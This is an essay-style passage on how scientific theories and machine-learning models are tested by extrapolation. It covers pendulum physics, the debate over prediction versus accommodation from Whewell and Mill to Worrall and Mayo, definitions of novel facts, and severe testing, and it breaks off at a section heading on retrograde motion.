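# Extrapolation as a test of scientific theories and machine-learning models

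## Fitting known data and predicting new phenomena

Extrapolation means using a theory, formula or trained computer model to predict values for cases that are outside the range of those used to develop it, or of a different kind. Scientists have long treated successful extrapolation as a test. A theory can fit existing observations simply because someone built it to fit them. Correctly predicting values that nobody has yet observed seems to be stronger evidence for a theory, but philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s over whether it is. The question now also matters to people who build machine-learning models of weather or planetary motion, because they need to know whether a model that fits its data will be accurate in other cases.

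### A pendulum at 10 degrees and at 90

A small weight hangs on a string 1.5 metres long. Someone pulls it a few degrees to one side, lets go, and measures its period, the time for one full swing there and back. Releases from 3, 5 and 8 degrees all give about 2.46 seconds. The obvious rule is that the period is constant. The value of that constant is the rule's only free parameter, meaning a number that a theory leaves to be set from data.

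For swings under 10 degrees, the constant-period rule is accurate to about 0.2 per cent, or five thousandths of a second for the 1.5-metre string. That error is too small to catch with a hand-held stopwatch in a single swing, since average human reaction time is about 0.2 seconds (Lima and Arun, *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*). At 90 degrees, with the string horizontal at release, the true period is 1.18 times the small-swing value, according to the exact figures in Gatland's *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (2007). The true period of the 1.5-metre string is then 2.90 seconds, and the rule's prediction is 15.3 per cent too short.

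Galileo held that a pendulum's swings all take the same time, however wide they are. According to Museo Galileo's *Isochronism of the pendulum*, he hoped to use this rule to measure local time at sea. Others tried wide swings and disagreed. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021), a hostile account of his work, names among them the French scholar Marin Mersenne and Galileo's own friend Guidobaldo del Monte. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli found that only small swings take equal time and that larger ones take longer. *Doubting, Testing, and Confirming Galileo* (2012) translates his 1651 account of the experiments.

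Newton's mechanics gives a different rule. Gravity pulls the weight straight down, but only the part of the pull that lies along the arc moves it, and that part is proportional to the sine of the angle θ between the string and the vertical. The equation of motion is

θ″ + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ″ is the angular acceleration, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the string. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives a period of T₀ = 2π√(L/g), with no mention of how wide the swing is, and this is the constant rule again. With the sine left in, the period depends on the release angle θ₀:

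T/T₀ = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + … , where x = sin(θ₀/2)

At 90 degrees, x² is one half. The three terms shown add up to 1.160, and the rest of the series brings the total to 1.180.

Both rules have a single free parameter, which is the period in one and the ratio g/L in the other. The same small swings determine both parameters, and both rules fit those swings about equally well. Their predictions differ at larger angles because the g/L rule makes the pull back towards the centre proportional to the sine of the angle, not to the angle itself. At 10 degrees the sine and the angle in radians differ by half a per cent, but at 90 degrees the sine is 1 and the angle is 1.57. The pull at 90 degrees is therefore much weaker than it would be if it were proportional to the angle, so the weight takes longer to return.

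Interpolation means estimating a value within the range or kind of cases used to fix a rule. After timing releases at 3 and 8 degrees, using the constant rule to estimate the period at 6 degrees is interpolation, while using it at 90 degrees is extrapolation. Neural network researchers have stricter geometrical definitions of both words. A new case can also differ in kind without being larger or later, so applying the rule to a pendulum on the Moon, or one swinging in oil, would be extrapolation even at 6 degrees.

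To calculate 2.90 seconds from the equation, a physicist also has to assume that the string does not stretch and that the air does not slow the weight. These are auxiliary assumptions, which are needed to draw an observable consequence from a theory and can be false even when the theory is true. Lima and Arun found that older stopwatch timings departed from the theoretical curve above 35 degrees, and they attributed this to air drag. So they built a pendulum that came closer to meeting the assumptions. They hung a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder from cotton sewing thread, because they had found that nylon stretched, and chose a length of 1.5 metres to keep the weight slow. They timed its passes through a laser beam, and their measurements up to 90 degrees lie closer to the curve than the older ones. An experimenter who trusted the older timings and overlooked air drag might have rejected a correct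 equation.

A rule can also give the right answer at 90 degrees because it was adjusted to fit a measurement made there. Suppose a defender of the constant rule sees the figure of 1.18 and adds a correction that grows with the square of the angle, choosing its size so that the rule gives 1.18 at 90 degrees. The table compares this patched rule with the constant rule and with Gatland's exact values, all as multiples of the small-swing period.

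| Release angle | Exact period | Constant rule | Patched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.004 | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| 30° | 1.017 | 1.000 | 1.020 |
| 60° | 1.073 | 1.000 | 1.080 |
| 75° | 1.119 | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| 90° | 1.180 | 1.000 | 1.180 |

The patched rule was made to match the correct value at 90 degrees, and it stays within 0.7 per cent at smaller angles. Beyond 90 degrees it becomes inaccurate. If a rigid rod replaces the string, so that the weight can start from 150 degrees, the patched rule gives 1.50 and the equation of motion gives 1.76.

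Philosophers call the patched rule's agreement at 90 degrees an accommodation, because someone built the rule to fit the data there. They call the equation's agreement at the same angle a prediction, meaning a correct consequence that the theory was not built to yield. The sine came from the geometry of the forces, and no one adjusted it to match wide swings.

### How evidence raises a theory's probability

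Philosophers say that evidence confirms a theory when it supports it, and confirmation in this sense can be slight. It need not amount to proof. A common way to make the idea exact is to treat belief as a matter of probability. Evidence E then supports a hypothesis H when H is more probable given E than it was before, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) writes as p(h|e) > p(h). Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the new value:

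P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both the cases where the hypothesis is true and those where it is false.

Suppose a sceptical student gives the equation of motion a probability of 0.2. Before measuring the period at 90 degrees, the student estimates the probability of a result between 1.17 and 1.19. The estimate is 0.9 if the equation is true, which leaves some room for a botched measurement, and 0.1 if it is false, because the period could then be many things. The student measures 1.18. The probability that the equation is true and the result falls in this range is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that the equation is false and the result falls in this range is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The new probability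 of the equation is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

If the student had timed another swing at 5 degrees and got 2.46 seconds again, the probability that the equation is true would have stayed at 0.2, because that result is about as likely if the equation is false as if it is true, say 0.9 either way. A result changes the probability of a theory only to the extent that the theory makes the result more or less likely than it would be otherwise. Timing a thousand small swings with a stopwatch would estimate g/L precisely but do almost nothing to decide between the equation and the constant rule.

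Bayes' rule has no term for when someone learned a result, or for whether the theory's author already knew it while writing the theory. Anyone who thinks these things matter has to show how they affect the probabilities.

### Training data, held-out data and a word with two meanings

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable parameters, sometimes billions of them. A computer sets their values by reducing the model's errors on a collection of examples called the training data. A model with enough parameters can match these examples and still be useless on any others, so researchers keep some examples out of training and usually measure how well the model works by its error on these held-out data.

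Testing on held-out examples catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but whether it tests extrapolation depends on where the held-out examples come from. Suppose someone times a hundred pendulum swings, all under 10 degrees, uses eighty chosen at random to set a constant period, and tests it on the other twenty. The error will be around 0.2 per cent or less. That figure holds for swings under 10 degrees, but at 90 degrees the same constant is 15 per cent too short. A random split puts the test cases in the same range as the training cases, so it mostly measures interpolation.

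Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a "prediction", including its output for an example it trained on or a label for a photograph taken years ago. Philosophers would call some of these outputs accommodations, and would not count others as predictions until they turned out correct. The machine-learning usage makes the difference between fitting known data and predicting new phenomena easy to overlook. A report that a model "predicts planetary positions with high accuracy" may mean only that it fits known positions.

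### Whewell and Mill

Two Victorians gave the dispute over whether prediction deserves special credit its modern form. William Whewell argued in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (2nd ed., 1847) that a hypothesis should predict phenomena as well as explain those already observed. He distinguished two grades of success. The first is predicting more facts of the same kind as those the hypothesis was made to explain, as when a pendulum law holds for a wider swing. Whewell thought this showed that the hypothesis contains a good deal of truth, since such agreement "cannot be the work of chance". He allowed that the hypothesis could still be wrong about the underlying structure, as was the ancient theory that planets ride on circles carried by other circles, which predicted eclipses correctly.

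Whewell thought much more of a hypothesis that also explained facts of a different kind, which its author never had in mind. Newton inferred universal gravitation from the motions of the Moon and planets, and it also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Whewell called this a consilience of inductions and said he knew of no false hypothesis in the history of science that had achieved it. Coko, in *Hypothesis and Consilience*, finds that many other nineteenth-century authors, among them the astronomer John Herschel, also reasoned that it would be an improbable coincidence for a false hypothesis to fit such varied facts.

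John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to make much of them. His example was the theory that light consists of vibrations in an invisible elastic fluid, the ether. The theory had led physicists to expect that two rays of light could meet and produce darkness, and experiments confirmed this. Mill argued that if light follows the laws of a vibrating fluid closely enough to fit everything already known, it is no great surprise that it follows them in one more respect. Even twenty such successes, in his view, would not prove that the fluid exists.

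Whewell answered in 1849 with an analogy to reading an inscription. If someone copies a long row of letters with the last half-dozen covered, and guesses those correctly, he must have worked out what the inscription means. Mill replied that a mistaken reading that fitted all the visible letters would probably fit the few hidden ones too, especially if the text had been written to have a double meaning.

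Mill and Whewell were closer than the insult suggests. Mill granted that the agreement between light and the wave theory was too great to be luck, but he denied that it revealed the cause, because different causes can obey the same law. Gravity and the brightness of a lamp, for example, both weaken with the square of the distance. Mill seems right about this, and Whewell's inscription does not answer the objection. Mill's claim about the hidden letters is weaker. If the visible letters are pendulum swings under 10 degrees, the constant-period rule fits them all but fails for larger swings. Mill's reply works when the hidden part of the inscription is small and much like the visible part, so the dispute depends on how much is hidden and how different it is.

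Predictivism is philosophers' current name for the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was made to fit it. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) illustrates the view's appeal with three scientists. The first makes a prediction from her theory and confirms it in a test. The second collects the evidence and then alters her theory to fit. The third does the same as the second, but in secret, and then announces the result as a prediction. Most people feel that the third has cheated by claiming more support for her theory than she has, but if timing is irrelevant to evidence, she has lied only about when she altered her theory.

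It is harder than it looks to say exactly what she lied about, because "new" has more than one meaning. Decades before Newton published his mechanics in 1687, Riccioli knew that wide pendulum swings take longer than narrow ones. The long period at 90 degrees was therefore known before the equation of motion, although nobody had used it to build the equation.

It is also not obvious why predicting new data should support a hypothesis more than fitting known data. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that these grounds are what give it the extra support. A pure guess gains no support from having been made before the data were seen. The pendulum example can be read this way, since the rest of mechanics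 already supported the equation of motion, while the patched rule had no such support.

For the pendulum, one can calculate how large a swing a test needs for the rival rules to differ by more than the clock's error. According to the error figures in Lima and Arun, a swing of just over 7 degrees is enough if the timing is good to 0.1 per cent. With timing good to 1 per cent, it takes about 23 degrees. But the calculation needs both rules written out. Where a theory has no worked-out rival, or the model is a neural network that nobody can read as a formula, the tester has to choose how far to extrapolate without this calculation.

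## What makes a prediction new

Riccioli timed wide pendulum swings before Newton published his mechanics, but his timings were new in the sense that nobody had used them to build the theory. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have proposed several definitions of a new fact, most of them to fix a fault in an earlier one. They want a definition that includes the facts that support a theory most strongly and excludes those that the theory fits only because someone adjusted it.

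### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper came to the subject by asking what makes a theory scientific. As a boy he became convinced that Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could explain anything that happened, because their supporters could always adjust the explanation afterwards. Einstein's relativity, by contrast, implied particular observations that might have turned out otherwise. Popper wrote in 1963 that only risky predictions should count in a theory's favour. A prediction is risky if, "unenlightened by the theory in question", we would have expected something incompatible with the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that no evidence, including a successful risky prediction, could make a theory probable, and that scientists should accept a surviving theory tentatively until a test refutes it.

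Imre Lakatos developed Popper's approach around 1970 and applied it to whole sequences of theories, which he called research programmes. A research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters never give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when the data disagree. For example, Newton's laws could be the core and the number of planets part of the belt.

Changing a theory's auxiliary assumptions is often reasonable, but people also rescue bad theories that way. Some eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight when burned, a few suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), notes that even some supporters of phlogiston found this unconvincing. Lakatos judges such changes by whether each new version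 of the theory predicts some fact that nobody expected. If it does, he calls the research programme theoretically progressive, and if observers then find the predicted facts, he calls it empirically progressive too.

Lakatos's strict wording requires a fact that is "improbable in the light of, or even forbidden" by earlier knowledge. Philosophers call this temporal novelty, because a fact qualifies only if it was unknown when the theory was proposed. The standard counterexample is Mercury's orbit, which slowly turns in a way that Newtonian physics could not account for. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein explained it, but Syrjänen (2022) points out in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that everyone still counts it as very strong support for general relativity.

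The strict wording excludes Mercury, so Lakatos tried to include such cases by also counting known facts that a theory explains in a new way. According to Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988), Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar objected that almost all of a new theory's consequences could then pass for new explanations, because the theory changes the way many of its terms connect to the world.

Judging novelty by dates also has odd consequences when the dates are close together. Syrjänen imagines a theorist who is unaware of a result that another scientist has just found but not yet published. Because the result came before the theory, it is not temporally novel, even though the theorist could not have used it. It would have been novel if the other scientist had found it a month later. It is hard to see why that month should affect how well the result supports the theory.

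### Facts that the theory was not built to fit

In 1973 Zahar proposed judging a fact's novelty by the theorist's purpose rather than by when the fact became known. He defined a fact as novel for a hypothesis if it lay outside the "problem-situation" that guided the theorist in constructing the hypothesis. On his account, Einstein was not trying to explain Mercury's orbit, and the explanation was unexpected.

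Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that Zahar had conflated two kinds of novelty. Zahar defined a fact as new if it was not one of the problems the theorist set out to solve, which Gardner called problem-novelty. But Zahar's point about Mercury was that Einstein had not used its orbit to build the theory, which Gardner called use-novelty. A fact is use-novel if the theory was not built to fit it, even if the theorist set out to explain it. Suppose a physicist sets out to explain wide pendulum swings and derives the equation of motion from the forces on the weight, without using any timings of wide swings. The period at 90 degrees would then be use-novel but not problem-novel.

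Use-novelty became the usual definition. The philosopher John Worrall summed it up in 1978 by saying that "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it. Douglas and Magnus observe that the change made novelty harder to establish. It is fairly easy to find out when someone discovered a fact, but much harder to find out whether a theorist used it.

Carrier uses Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion to show how hard it can be to find out which facts prompted a theory. Different historians trace its origin to an article on burning sulphur and phosphorus, to the puzzle of diamonds that vanish at high temperatures, to the gas that bubbles off when metals are recovered from their oxides, to a general theory of gases, to the composition of acids, and to the weight that metals gain when heated in air. If a fact that prompted a theory cannot support it, then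 the gas can support Lavoisier's theory only if he started from something else, and the same is true of the gain in weight. One historian Carrier quotes thinks nobody will ever know exactly what set Lavoisier to work. The theory and the experiments are the same on every account of its origin, so it would be strange if we could not judge whether the experiments support the theory until historians agreed on how it began.

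Gardner hoped to avoid this difficulty with a simpler rule, under which a fact is novel if the person who constructed the theory did not know it at the time. The rule also excludes known facts that a theorist tailored the theory to without realising it. Carrier replies that colleagues usually have only the theorist's word for what he knew. The rule also seems to favour ignorance, because if two people reach the same theory from the same evidence, the one who knows less about everything else gets more support for it.

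### The theorist's state of mind

The main objection to use-novelty is that support should depend on the theory and the evidence, not on a scientist's thinking. Alan Musgrave argued in 1974 that two scientists may reach the same theory by different routes, one using a certain fact and the other not. Under use-novelty, the fact would support the theory as the second scientist proposed it but not as the first did, which makes confirmation "a person-relative affair". Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, agrees that a definition with this consequence would be absurd.

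Barnes uses "biographicalism" for the view that facts about scientists' lives bear on how well evidence supports their theories, and he collects several angry rejections of it. Gardner objected on practical grounds that what a theorist knew and intended often comes to light only when historians read unpublished papers, years after other scientists had to decide which theory to work on. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in confirmation*, argues that counting such historical accidents leads to conflicting judgements, and that a theory of confirmation should exclude them.

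Worrall replies that the theorist's actual use of a fact is only a clue to whether the fact was needed to reach the theory. He counts a fact as novel if the theory could have been reached without it, even if the theorist used it.

The patched pendulum rule needed the timing at 90 degrees to set the size of its correction, but the equation of motion did not. Even if Newton had studied Riccioli's results closely, he would not have needed them for the equation. If a prediction is new whenever the theory was built without needing the result, the answer is the same for both of Musgrave's scientists.

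Worrall's example is the way Mars periodically seems to drift backwards across the sky. Astronomers had known of this for centuries before Copernicus. If the planets circle the Sun, the drift follows with almost no further assumptions, because the Earth overtakes Mars on a smaller and faster orbit. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add an extra circle to Mars's path and choose its size and speed to produce the drift. So the drift is novel for Copernicus's theory in Worrall's sense, even though Copernicus knew about it.

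This reply meets Musgrave's objection, but according to Carrier, its test gives clear results only at two extremes. Nobody needs an undiscovered fact to build a theory, and anyone who sets a free parameter from data needs that data. Most of the interesting cases, including Lavoisier's, involve known facts that fall between these extremes. To apply the test to Lavoisier's case, one would have to show that a chemist could have reached the oxygen theory without knowing that heated metals gain weight.

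### Facts that the best rival cannot explain

Musgrave himself counts a fact as novel for a theory if the best available rival does not also imply it, either because the rival contradicts the fact or because it has no bearing on it. By this definition, Mercury's orbit is novel for general relativity because Newtonian physics gets it wrong, even if Einstein had the orbit in mind when he developed the theory.

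Worrall's counterexample is the precession of the equinoxes, which Whewell cited as a success for Newton's theory. General relativity implies the precession just as naturally, but under Musgrave's definition the precession cannot support it. The definition also implies that the precession stopped supporting Newton's theory once Einstein had published, because general relativity then became the best rival to Newton's theory, even though nothing about the theory or the Earth had changed. Worrall argues convincingly that a fact implied by two theories can support both, even though it doesn't help in choosing between them.

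Worrall objects that the definition also favors whichever theory is amended first. If two theories both fail to explain a new result, and the supporters of one simply add the result to it as an extra clause, theirs becomes the only theory that implies the result and so gets the credit. Carrier answers this objection by requiring that the same hypothesis also explain at least one further, independent fact that the rival does not. Barnes rejects Musgrave's definition because he thinks it makes predictivism trivially true, since evidence obviously supports a theory more when no other plausible theory explains it.

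### Leplin, Barnes and Alai

Scientific realists believe that successful theories in mature sciences are at least approximately true, and many argue that a long run of novel successes would otherwise be a miracle. In 1997, Jarrett Leplin proposed two conditions that together make a result novel enough for this argument. The independence condition requires that one can reconstruct the reasoning that leads to the theory without citing the result, even in a general form. The uniqueness condition requires that no other theory gives a good reason to expect the result when the theory first explains it. Leplin added uniqueness because, if two incompatible theories both predict a result, at least one must have succeeded by luck, and luck could then explain the other's success too.

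Critics objected to both conditions. Leplin's reconstruction has to start from the weakest premises that still yield the theory. Richard Healey argued that premises this weak may always include the result as one half of an "either-or" statement. If so, no result is ever novel for any theory. Others objected to uniqueness, arguing that a rival theory invented ten years later threatens the original theory's claim to truth as much as one that existed from the start.

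Barnes bases novelty on why a scientist believes a theory rather than on how the scientist came up with it. A fact has endorsement novelty relative to a scientist if the scientist publicly gives the theory a probability high enough to endorse it, based on evidence that does not include observations of that fact. On this account, prediction is a matter of degree, because a scientist who endorses a theory more strongly also predicts its consequences more strongly.

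This definition explicitly makes novelty depend on the person. Barnes can accept that because he treats endorsement as evidence. A reputable scientist's confidence suggests to others that there are good grounds for the theory, and a successful prediction then suggests that those grounds were sound. But a student might write down the equation of motion as an exercise, without knowing whether to believe it, and then measure the period at 90 degrees. The result is not endorsement-novel for the student, who endorsed nothing beforehand, yet it fits the equation just as well as if a professor had endorsed it.

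In 2014, Mario Alai defined a fact as functionally novel for a theory if theorists did not need it to construct the theory or its auxiliary assumptions, it was improbable beforehand, and it differs in kind from the data used in the construction. Improbability and difference come in degrees, so a fact can be more or less novel. Alai does not require Leplin's uniqueness condition, so a fact can be functionally novel for two theories, in which case it cannot settle which of them is true.

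### Four cases

The table applies the main definitions to four successes. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit, which was already known. The bright spot is a point of light in the middle of a small disc's shadow. Poisson derived it from Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light in 1819 as a consequence he considered absurd, and Arago then looked and found it. Mendeleev predicted the element gallium from a gap in his periodic table before any chemist had isolated it.

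The fourth is a hospital scan that doctors had already diagnosed. Researchers withheld it when they trained a model on other scans from the same hospital, and the model then made the same diagnosis as the doctors. These philosophers were writing about scientific theories, so the last column extends their wording to a case they did not discuss.

| Definition | Mercury's orbit | Bright spot | Gallium | Held-out scan |
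|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper and Lakatos: unexpected fact | No, already known | Yes | Yes | No, already diagnosed |
| Zahar: problem-novelty | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No, reading such scans was the problem |
| Gardner and Worrall: use-novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Musgrave: best rival does not imply it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a rival table implied it | Only if the best rival model gets it wrong |
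| Leplin: independence and uniqueness | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a rival table implied it | No |
| Barnes: endorsement novelty | Depends on Einstein's grounds | Yes, relative to Fresnel | Yes, relative to Mendeleev | Only if someone endorsed the model before the test |
| Alai: functional novelty | High | High | Improbable, but not very different | Low |

The bright spot passes every test, which may be why philosophers cite it so often. Mercury is marked "disputed" because historians and philosophers disagree about what Einstein had in mind while he worked on the theory. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014) report in *Introduction* that Barnes uses gallium, among other cases, to defend endorsement novelty.

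The definitions disagree most about the scan. It is use-novel, provided that the researchers did not use it to choose between versions of the model. It fails Leplin's independence condition, because the training relied on many other scans that show the same general pattern. It would probably fail uniqueness too, since another model trained on the same scans would likely give the same diagnosis. Anyone who reports good results on held-out data as successful prediction is relying on use-novelty, one of the easiest of these definitions to satisfy.

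### How far the new fact is from the old ones

A fact can be use-novel and still be almost identical to the data used to build the theory. If someone bases the constant pendulum rule on releases at 3, 5 and 8 degrees and then times a release at 6 degrees, the result is use-novel and temporally novel, but it is almost no evidence of whether the rule holds for wide swings. Extrapolation requires a fact that is outside the range of the data used to build the theory, or of a different kind, and most definitions of novelty do not mention this requirement.

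Whewell gave the most credit to hypotheses that explain facts of a different kind from those considered in forming them. Under Henry Frankel's 1979 definition, a fact is not novel if it resembles one that members of the same research programme have already used to support a theory aimed at the same problems. Alai makes difference from the old facts a separate condition. Popper's and Musgrave's definitions favour distant facts only indirectly, because a result just like the old ones is unsurprising, and rival theories that fit the same data often agree close to those data and diverge further away, as the two pendulum rules do.

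Applying a condition like Alai's requires deciding when two facts are different. Carrier proposes counting each lawlike relation between two measurable quantities as one fact. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, is one fact, and the ideal gas law, which adds temperature, contains three. Torricelli's hypothesis that the air has weight and presses on everything below it also accounts for three facts: suction pumps cannot raise water more than about ten metres; a heavier liquid rises less, in proportion to its weight; and a column of liquid stands lower on a mountain than at sea level. Repeating the mountain experiment on other mountains only tests the third fact again.

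Under Carrier's proposal, the held-out scan adds no new fact, which seems right. But a scan from a hospital on another continent would add none either, because it tests the same relation between scans and diagnoses. The proposal has the same problem with the pendulum. Period against release angle is a single relation, yet the rule that the period is constant holds at 5 degrees and fails badly at 90. The proposal distinguishes kinds of fact, but a theory can also fail within a single relation, at values far from those it fits well.

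A prediction can be improbable without being far from the data already known. Alai (2023), in *Bayesian "No Miracle Argument" and the Priors of Truth*, counts the existence and exact properties of new chemical elements among very risky predictions, and a guess would have had little chance of getting gallium right. But Mendeleev worked out gallium's properties from those of the elements around its gap in the periodic table, so the prediction was closer to interpolation than its fame suggests. For a pendulum, the distance from the old data is an angle. Many theories have no single quantity that measures this distance, and the philosopher Carl Hempel suspected that there is no sharp logical rule for telling one fact from another.

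## Whether data used to build a theory can also support it

Use-novelty matters only if data used to build a theory support it less than other data do. Some philosophers go further and hold that data used to build a theory give it no support at all, which is called the null-support thesis. This thesis has simple counterexamples, and much of the later debate is about when scientists may use the same data both to build and to support a theory.

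### Facts with no chance of refuting a theory

Giere, in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, compares a test to the ancient ordeal, which was supposed to show whether an accused person was guilty but could not do so if everyone passed. In a 1984 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied this idea to known facts. If a scientist builds a model from certain facts, then "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so the model's fit to them is no evidence that the hypothesis is true. For example, the defender of the patched pendulum rule chose the correction to give 1.18 at 90 degrees, and would have chosen a bigger one if the measurement had been 1.30.

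Colin Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. A finished hypothesis has a fixed content, so a given result either contradicts it or doesn't. Only the experiment could have turned out differently, and a measurement of 1.30 would refute the patched rule as it stands. Howson is right about the finished rule, but Giere's worry applies to the procedure that produced it, which would have produced a rule to fit any measurement.

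Howson's counterexample is harder to answer. Suppose an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, 1,000 times in all, and gets black 300 times. Standard statistics gives the hypothesis that 30 per cent of the tickets are black, give or take about 3 percentage points. This hypothesis comes only from the draws, and the draws are also very good evidence for it.

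The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives an even simpler example. A teacher adds up the SAT scores of everyone in a logic class, divides by the number of students, and concludes that the average is 1121. The scores the teacher used to arrive at this claim also establish that it is true.

Worrall objects that the average is not a real hypothesis, because it follows from the scores by arithmetic and no score could have refuted it. Votsis answers by supposing that someone guesses 1121 from experience of how logic students usually do. We would check the guess by collecting the scores and calculating their average, and if it came to 1121, the scores would fully support the guess. It would be odd if the same scores gave no support to the same claim just because someone calculated the average before making it. The null-support thesis is therefore false as a general rule, although it still seems right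 about the patched pendulum.

### Severe tests

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that people who value novelty really want severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and probably would not have fit them if it were false. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, adds that people have not tested a conjecture severely if they keep it after doing little that could have refuted it.

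On this view, Giere's argument depends on an ambiguity. A hypothesis built from data will fit them "no matter what", which could mean no matter what the data are, or no matter whether the hypothesis is true. Only the second would make the fit worthless. The class average was bound to fit any set of scores, but correct addition cannot produce a false average. The fit also supports the urn hypothesis, because if 40 per cent of the tickets were really black, the chance of drawing 300 or fewer black tickets in 1,000 tries would be less than one in a billion. The fit does not support the patched rule, which was sure to match the period at 90 degrees whether or not the true correction grows with the square of the angle.

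Mayo also describes the February 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, all after the first news reports, and nobody gave their claims much weight. Within a week, investigators had used an identification number on a piece of chassis to trace the van that carried the bomb to the man who rented it. Both the callers and the investigators based their claims on known facts. But a caller who had no part in the bombing could have made the same claim, whereas the number would be very unlikely to have led to that rental if another vehicle had carried the bomb.

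Searching through data for patterns often makes a test less severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. Suppose a researcher runs independent tests on 100 such pairs, none of them really related, and counts a correlation as significant if chance would produce one at least that strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. About five pairs will pass, and the chance that at least one will is over 99 per cent, so a researcher who reports only the successes will almost always have something to report. If the researcher had tested only one pair, named in advance, the chance of a false success would have been 5 per cent.

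Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober object that Mayo uses two definitions of severity. For the class average, she asks whether that particular hypothesis would have fitted the data if it were false, but for the correlations, she asks whether the search would have turned up some fitting hypothesis or other. Mayo accepts that there are two versions but says they express one idea. The difference matters in practice because a reported correlation can look well tested when readers don't know how many others the researcher tried.

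A novel prediction does not guarantee a severe test either. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that even when a theorist makes a prediction before the result is known, the experimenter knows the prediction. An experimenter who expects a certain number may stop looking for errors once the measurement matches it.

### Sodium light and Fresnel's spot

Worrall keeps more of the original idea of use-novelty by asking which part of a theory the data support. Most theories have a core that leaves some numbers open, and scientists use data to set those numbers and get a specific version of the theory. The core of the nineteenth-century wave theory was that light consists of waves in an elastic medium. That core did not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so physicists had to measure it.

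One way was to shine the light through two narrow slits and measure the bright and dark bands, called fringes, on a screen behind them. The wave theory gives the wavelength λ as

λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

where d is the distance between the slits, D the distance from the slits to the screen, and X the distance from the central bright fringe to the next one. Suppose the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart, the screen is 1 metre away, and X is 1.18 millimetres. The wavelength is then 0.00059 millimetres.

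Anyone who already accepts the wave theory now has nearly conclusive evidence for the version with this wavelength. Someone who thinks light is a stream of particles has no new reason to change their mind, because the theory would have accepted a different spacing just as easily, with a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support, since it depends on having other grounds for the core. (That there are fringes at all is a separate fact, and the spacing measurement does not use it up.)

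Conditional support is easy to get. Worrall's example is a creationist who holds that God made the world in 4004 BC and, when shown fossils, adds that God put bone-like objects and pictures of skeletons in the rocks. For someone already committed to creation in 4004 BC, the fossils are excellent evidence for this version of it, but they are no reason to adopt that commitment in the first place.

One way a theory's core can gain support of its own is for a version fixed by one set of data to predict something else correctly. With the wavelength set at 0.00059 millimetres, the wave theory implies that sodium light passing through a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide will leave the first dark band 5.9 millimetres from the centre of a screen 1 metre away. Nothing is left to adjust, so finding the band there supports the wave theory itself as well as the wavelength assigned to sodium light.

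The wave theory of light followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Fresnel and Arago found that the fringes disappear if the light from the two slits is polarised at right angles. This more or less forced wave theorists to say that light vibrates across its direction of travel and not along it, but it gave sceptics no reason to believe in waves. William Rowan Hamilton then predicted that such waves would produce previously unknown effects in crystals, and Humphrey Lloyd confirmed this with experiments that sceptics had to take seriously.

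The other way is for a fact to follow from the theory's core with only natural further assumptions. Worrall's favourite example is Fresnel's bright spot. When a lamp, a small round disc and a screen are in line, every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the centre of its shadow. Waves bending round the edge therefore reach the centre in step, reinforce each other and make it bright, whatever their wavelength. No one had to set a number from data to get this result.

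Worrall thinks the spot would have been equally strong evidence if people had known about it for years. He says the same of the fringes at the edge of a straight screen, which were well known before Fresnel explained them. Douglas and Magnus cite Giere and Worrall on opposite sides of a separate question, whether scientists at the time gave the spot extra credit for being new.

Votsis objects that Worrall writes very little about what makes an assumption natural, and that his account gives conflicting results when either of two data sets could fix the same number. Suppose one physicist calculates the wavelength from the two-slit pattern and uses it to predict the single-slit pattern, while another does the reverse. The single-slit data then support the core of the wave theory for the first physicist but not for the second. Worrall replies that both have shown that the wave theory needs one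 pattern to set the wavelength and then predicts the other correctly. That seems a good answer if the aim is to compare theories by their overall success, but it leaves no fixed answer to how much either pattern alone supports the wave theory.

### Retrograde motion in Ptolemy and Copernicus

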